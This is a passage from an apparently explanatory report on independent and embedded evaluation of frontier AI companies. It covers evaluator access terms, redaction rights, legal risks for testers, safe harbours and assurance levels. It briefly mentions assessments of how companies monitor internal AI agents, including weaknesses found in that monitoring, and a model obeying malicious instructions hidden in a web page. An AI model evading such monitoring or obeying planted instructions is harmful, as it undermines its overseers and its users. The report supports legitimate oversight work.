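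GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that embedding allows stronger security controls. It recommends starting with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether the models behave as their developers intend. It also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on the subject, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

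1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may remove material only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
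4. The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding doesn't depend on avoiding them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The signatories also want companies to give more access to independent researchers outside, because embedded evaluators can't meet every need for oversight.

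### Companies' objections

Advocates of access accept the privacy objection more readily than any other, and the open letter exempts customers' sensitive data. But this exemption makes behaviour harder to audit, because conversation logs are the best record of what a chatbot does to its users. A team with full access to a company's training records could still know very little about the people who talk to its chatbot.

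Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the commercially sensitive material the company can't publish. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses). Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to restrict who sees the material and what they may repeat, but not to refuse auditors altogether.

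Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarise it for the auditors. This would protect the material, but the auditors would also have to verify the summary, since a model can omit or misjudge an important passage.

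Another objection to giving auditors access is that they could copy the model. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use an ordinary API to infer features of a secret model, extract some of its training data or train a rival on its answers. But paying customers have the same API, so refusing it to auditors protects very little. The objection is stronger for logprobs and hidden layers, which most customers can't get. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to expose a model's internals could negotiate to provide more data or computing power instead. Their experiments indicate that this works for measuring a fairness gap but much less well for detecting swapped answers.

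Outsiders may also lose or misuse the data they receive. Anthropic says that some of its safety information would help malicious actors, and each evaluator that holds such information is another target for theft. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an address that staff had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. Having evaluators work on the company's own machines reduces this risk but lets the company see what they are doing.

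### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

Goyal and colleagues report that the six-day outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. These terms are better suited to checking known facts than to investigating, because researchers who find a new question have no right to pursue it.

The breach increased pressure on companies to admit outsiders for longer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" on 12 September. The open letter followed six days later.

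On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, since a bank can't choose to stop hosting its inspectors.

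OpenAI's programme began a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo Research and Transluce are public in some detail, and the table compares them with the two earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | Three researchers for six days | Seven agreed questions, no queries to the main model | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
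| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December | A few models, selected internal tests, many transcripts | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results about internal-only models |

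OpenAI's terms fall short of the letter's fifth condition. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected most to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards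 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but thinks it does not meet Altman's promise. He also doubts that Goodfire's part counts as an outside assessment. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little evidence about them.

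Employees also need protection if evaluators are to learn anything from them. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. Their *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* describes former colleagues who had become afraid to speak openly and were unsure which work with outsiders the company still allowed. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. The three have a grievance, and their account doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But it does identify a gap in the open letter, whose fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who help them.

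### Who controls what evaluators publish

A company can influence a report it didn't write, most strongly by holding a veto over it. Anthropic had a veto over METR's earlier work for the company, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

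That is reassuring about this review, but a veto makes published reviews as a whole less trustworthy, because readers never see the ones a company blocked. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies block two of those three. The public sees eight reviews, only one of them unfavourable, and concludes that problems are less than half as common as the evaluators found. Announcing each assessment before it starts, as Transluce did, makes a blocked review harder to hide, since readers will notice if no report appears.

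Redaction is a milder form of control, and its effect depends on what the company removes. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed each of the five redactions Anthropic made to a review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR had minor objections to two of the labels but thought that publishing the passages would have somewhat harmed Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

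The outcome was different in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that the redactions had affected them, and list in general terms the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

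Anthropic's redaction rights did not stop METR from publishing unfavourable conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also concluded that they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. However, the redaction rights prevented outsiders from testing METR's conclusions, which is what worries Cotra. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

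The redaction terms are also less clear than they should be. Сизов quotes Anthropic as limiting redactions to narrow categories such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR's two November publications describe a right to redact any non-public information. The November work may have started under older terms. The difference matters to readers because a narrow list lets them guess what kind of fact is missing, while a right to redact anything non-public could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns.

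OpenAI also controls what Apollo can publish from conversations with its employees. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. But if an employee tells Apollo about a problem that left no written trace, Apollo can't make it public unless OpenAI confirms it.

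Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. That right is a useful minimum, and a full report to someone with authority over the company can add to it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

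### A few insiders or many outsiders

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have deep access, and at the other, many outside auditors have less access and more independence. Suppose an embedded team has a 60 percent chance of noticing a certain fault, and each of 20 outside groups has a 10 percent chance. If the groups work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But if the fault is visible only in training records, none of the outside groups can notice it, and adding more doesn't help.

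Who should receive the data therefore depends on the fault being investigated. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found several weaknesses in how the company monitored its own agents, according to METR's list of publications. Outsiders could not have found these by asking ChatGPT questions, however many of them tried. But outsiders found the racial gap in face classification and Facebook's missing users without needing an invitation.

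OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they are unlikely to reveal whether a chatbot gives teenagers bad advice or reinforces delusions. Researchers have studied these harms with test questions and donated conversations. Replacing outside research with embedded evaluation would leave them largely unexamined.

Embedded evaluators also have more to lose by offending a company. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the pilot, for example, and the two organisations plan a larger assessment in early 2027. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot beyond computing costs and facilities, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that employees of Anthropic supplied 32 percent of its 2025 revenue and employees of OpenAI another 6 percent, all as unconditional personal donations. These figures show how much of the money for this work comes from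 people whose fortunes depend on the companies under review. They don't show that the donors influence Transluce's findings, and publishing them lets readers judge for themselves. The open letter's first condition mentions ownership, business ties and payments that depend on findings, but it doesn't rule out this kind of funding.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access "may not amount to much" if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings do not influence decisions about new models.

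### Legal risks for outside testers

People who test a system without an invitation are usually bound by the company's terms of service, which they accept when they open an account. OpenAI's consumer terms have prohibited both automated extraction of the chatbot's output and attempts to bypass its safeguards. An audit that automates queries through the chat website could therefore break the terms, as could a test of the safeguards. The company can then close the account or, in principle, sue.

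Companies have closed the accounts of people investigating their systems. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. The artist Reid Southen lost his Midjourney account while testing whether the image generator reproduced copyrighted film scenes. A ban can end a study immediately. It also costs the company little and attracts less attention than a lawsuit, which is expensive for both sides.

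Criminal prosecution used to be the more frightening possibility in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and for years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed platform audits in 2014, challenged the law in court with other researchers. In 2020, a federal judge decided that violating a public website's terms of service for such research would not by itself be a crime under the Act.

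The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for everyone in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does that by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted parts for a forbidden purpose.

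By this reasoning, someone with a valid account who asks a chatbot questions for an audit is unlikely to be committing this crime, even if the terms forbid audits. But the Court did not decide whether a written policy can put part of a system off limits, or whether only technical barriers can. An appeals court had earlier ruled against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its connection. A tester who opens a new account after a ban is therefore in a weaker position than one who has never been warned.

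*Van Buren* also has no effect on contracts. The data company hiQ won an appeals court ruling in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the computer crime law, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research doesn't stop companies from suing. The policy was written for research on security flaws, so it may not cover tests for racial bias.

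In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to close their accounts. Keeping the second promise requires some way to tell a researcher from an attacker, since both may send the same harmful request. The proposal would let trusted third parties, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance, and would give anyone whose account was closed a fair appeal.

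Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments as well as companies offer safe harbours, but only to auditors who follow established good practice. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for harm that a test causes. The Hugging Face breach, which began in a testing environment, shows why that matters.

Companies have adopted parts of this. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, after seeing a draft of their paper, extended its promise to security researchers to cover academic research on model safety. OpenAI also started a public programme on 26 March 2026 that pays people who report safety flaws, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse*. SecurityBrief US explains that older programmes concentrated on software faults, while this one accepts reports of problems with a model's behaviour, such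 as obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

A reward programme is still a poor substitute for a right to audit. It suits a single flaw that the company can reproduce and fix, but an audit may need thousands of ordinary questions to reveal a pattern that has no simple fix. The company also receives the findings first. OpenAI asks people who report vulnerabilities not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. That is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but without a deadline, a company could delay publication by delaying the fix. Security researchers often give companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

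### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose stating this on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

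Level 1 is current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers of advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, where auditors have more access to non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. An inquiry limited to seven agreed questions could hardly qualify for level 2, however skilled the investigators. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception serious enough to change the result. They would need, among other things, a way to show that a company's logs are complete, and cryptographic proofs can't show this if the company never recorded some conversations.

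The levels would help only if auditors applied them honestly. A company that pays its auditor might look for one who awards a higher level for less work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard terms of engagement, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and an official body to supervise auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the accounting firms of US public companies. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, so that an audit of one version of a model isn't used to certify a later version.

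### Matching data to recipients

In the table, "agreed" means people on different sides accept the release in some form, and "disputed" means they disagree about whether or on what terms to allow it. The entries for regulators assume that officials must keep private material confidential.

| Data | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulators | Embedded evaluators | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
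| Audit methods and conclusions | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | How much supporting evidence a company may remove |
| Totals from usage logs | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Who chooses the questions, and how small a group to report |
| Version and change history | Disputed | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Whether to publish system prompts and settings |
| Incident reports | Disputed | Disputed | Agreed | Agreed | Whether outsiders see each case or only a summary |
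| Internal test results and training records | Disputed | Disputed | Agreed | Agreed | Trade secrets, and who selects the records |
| Individual conversations | Only with users' consent | Disputed | Agreed where a law requires it | Disputed | Users' privacy against the need to read the replies |
| Logprobs | Disputed | Disputed | Agreed | Agreed | Whether outsiders could use them to copy a model |
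| Weights and activations of closed models | Companies refuse | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Whether the extra evidence justifies the risk of theft |
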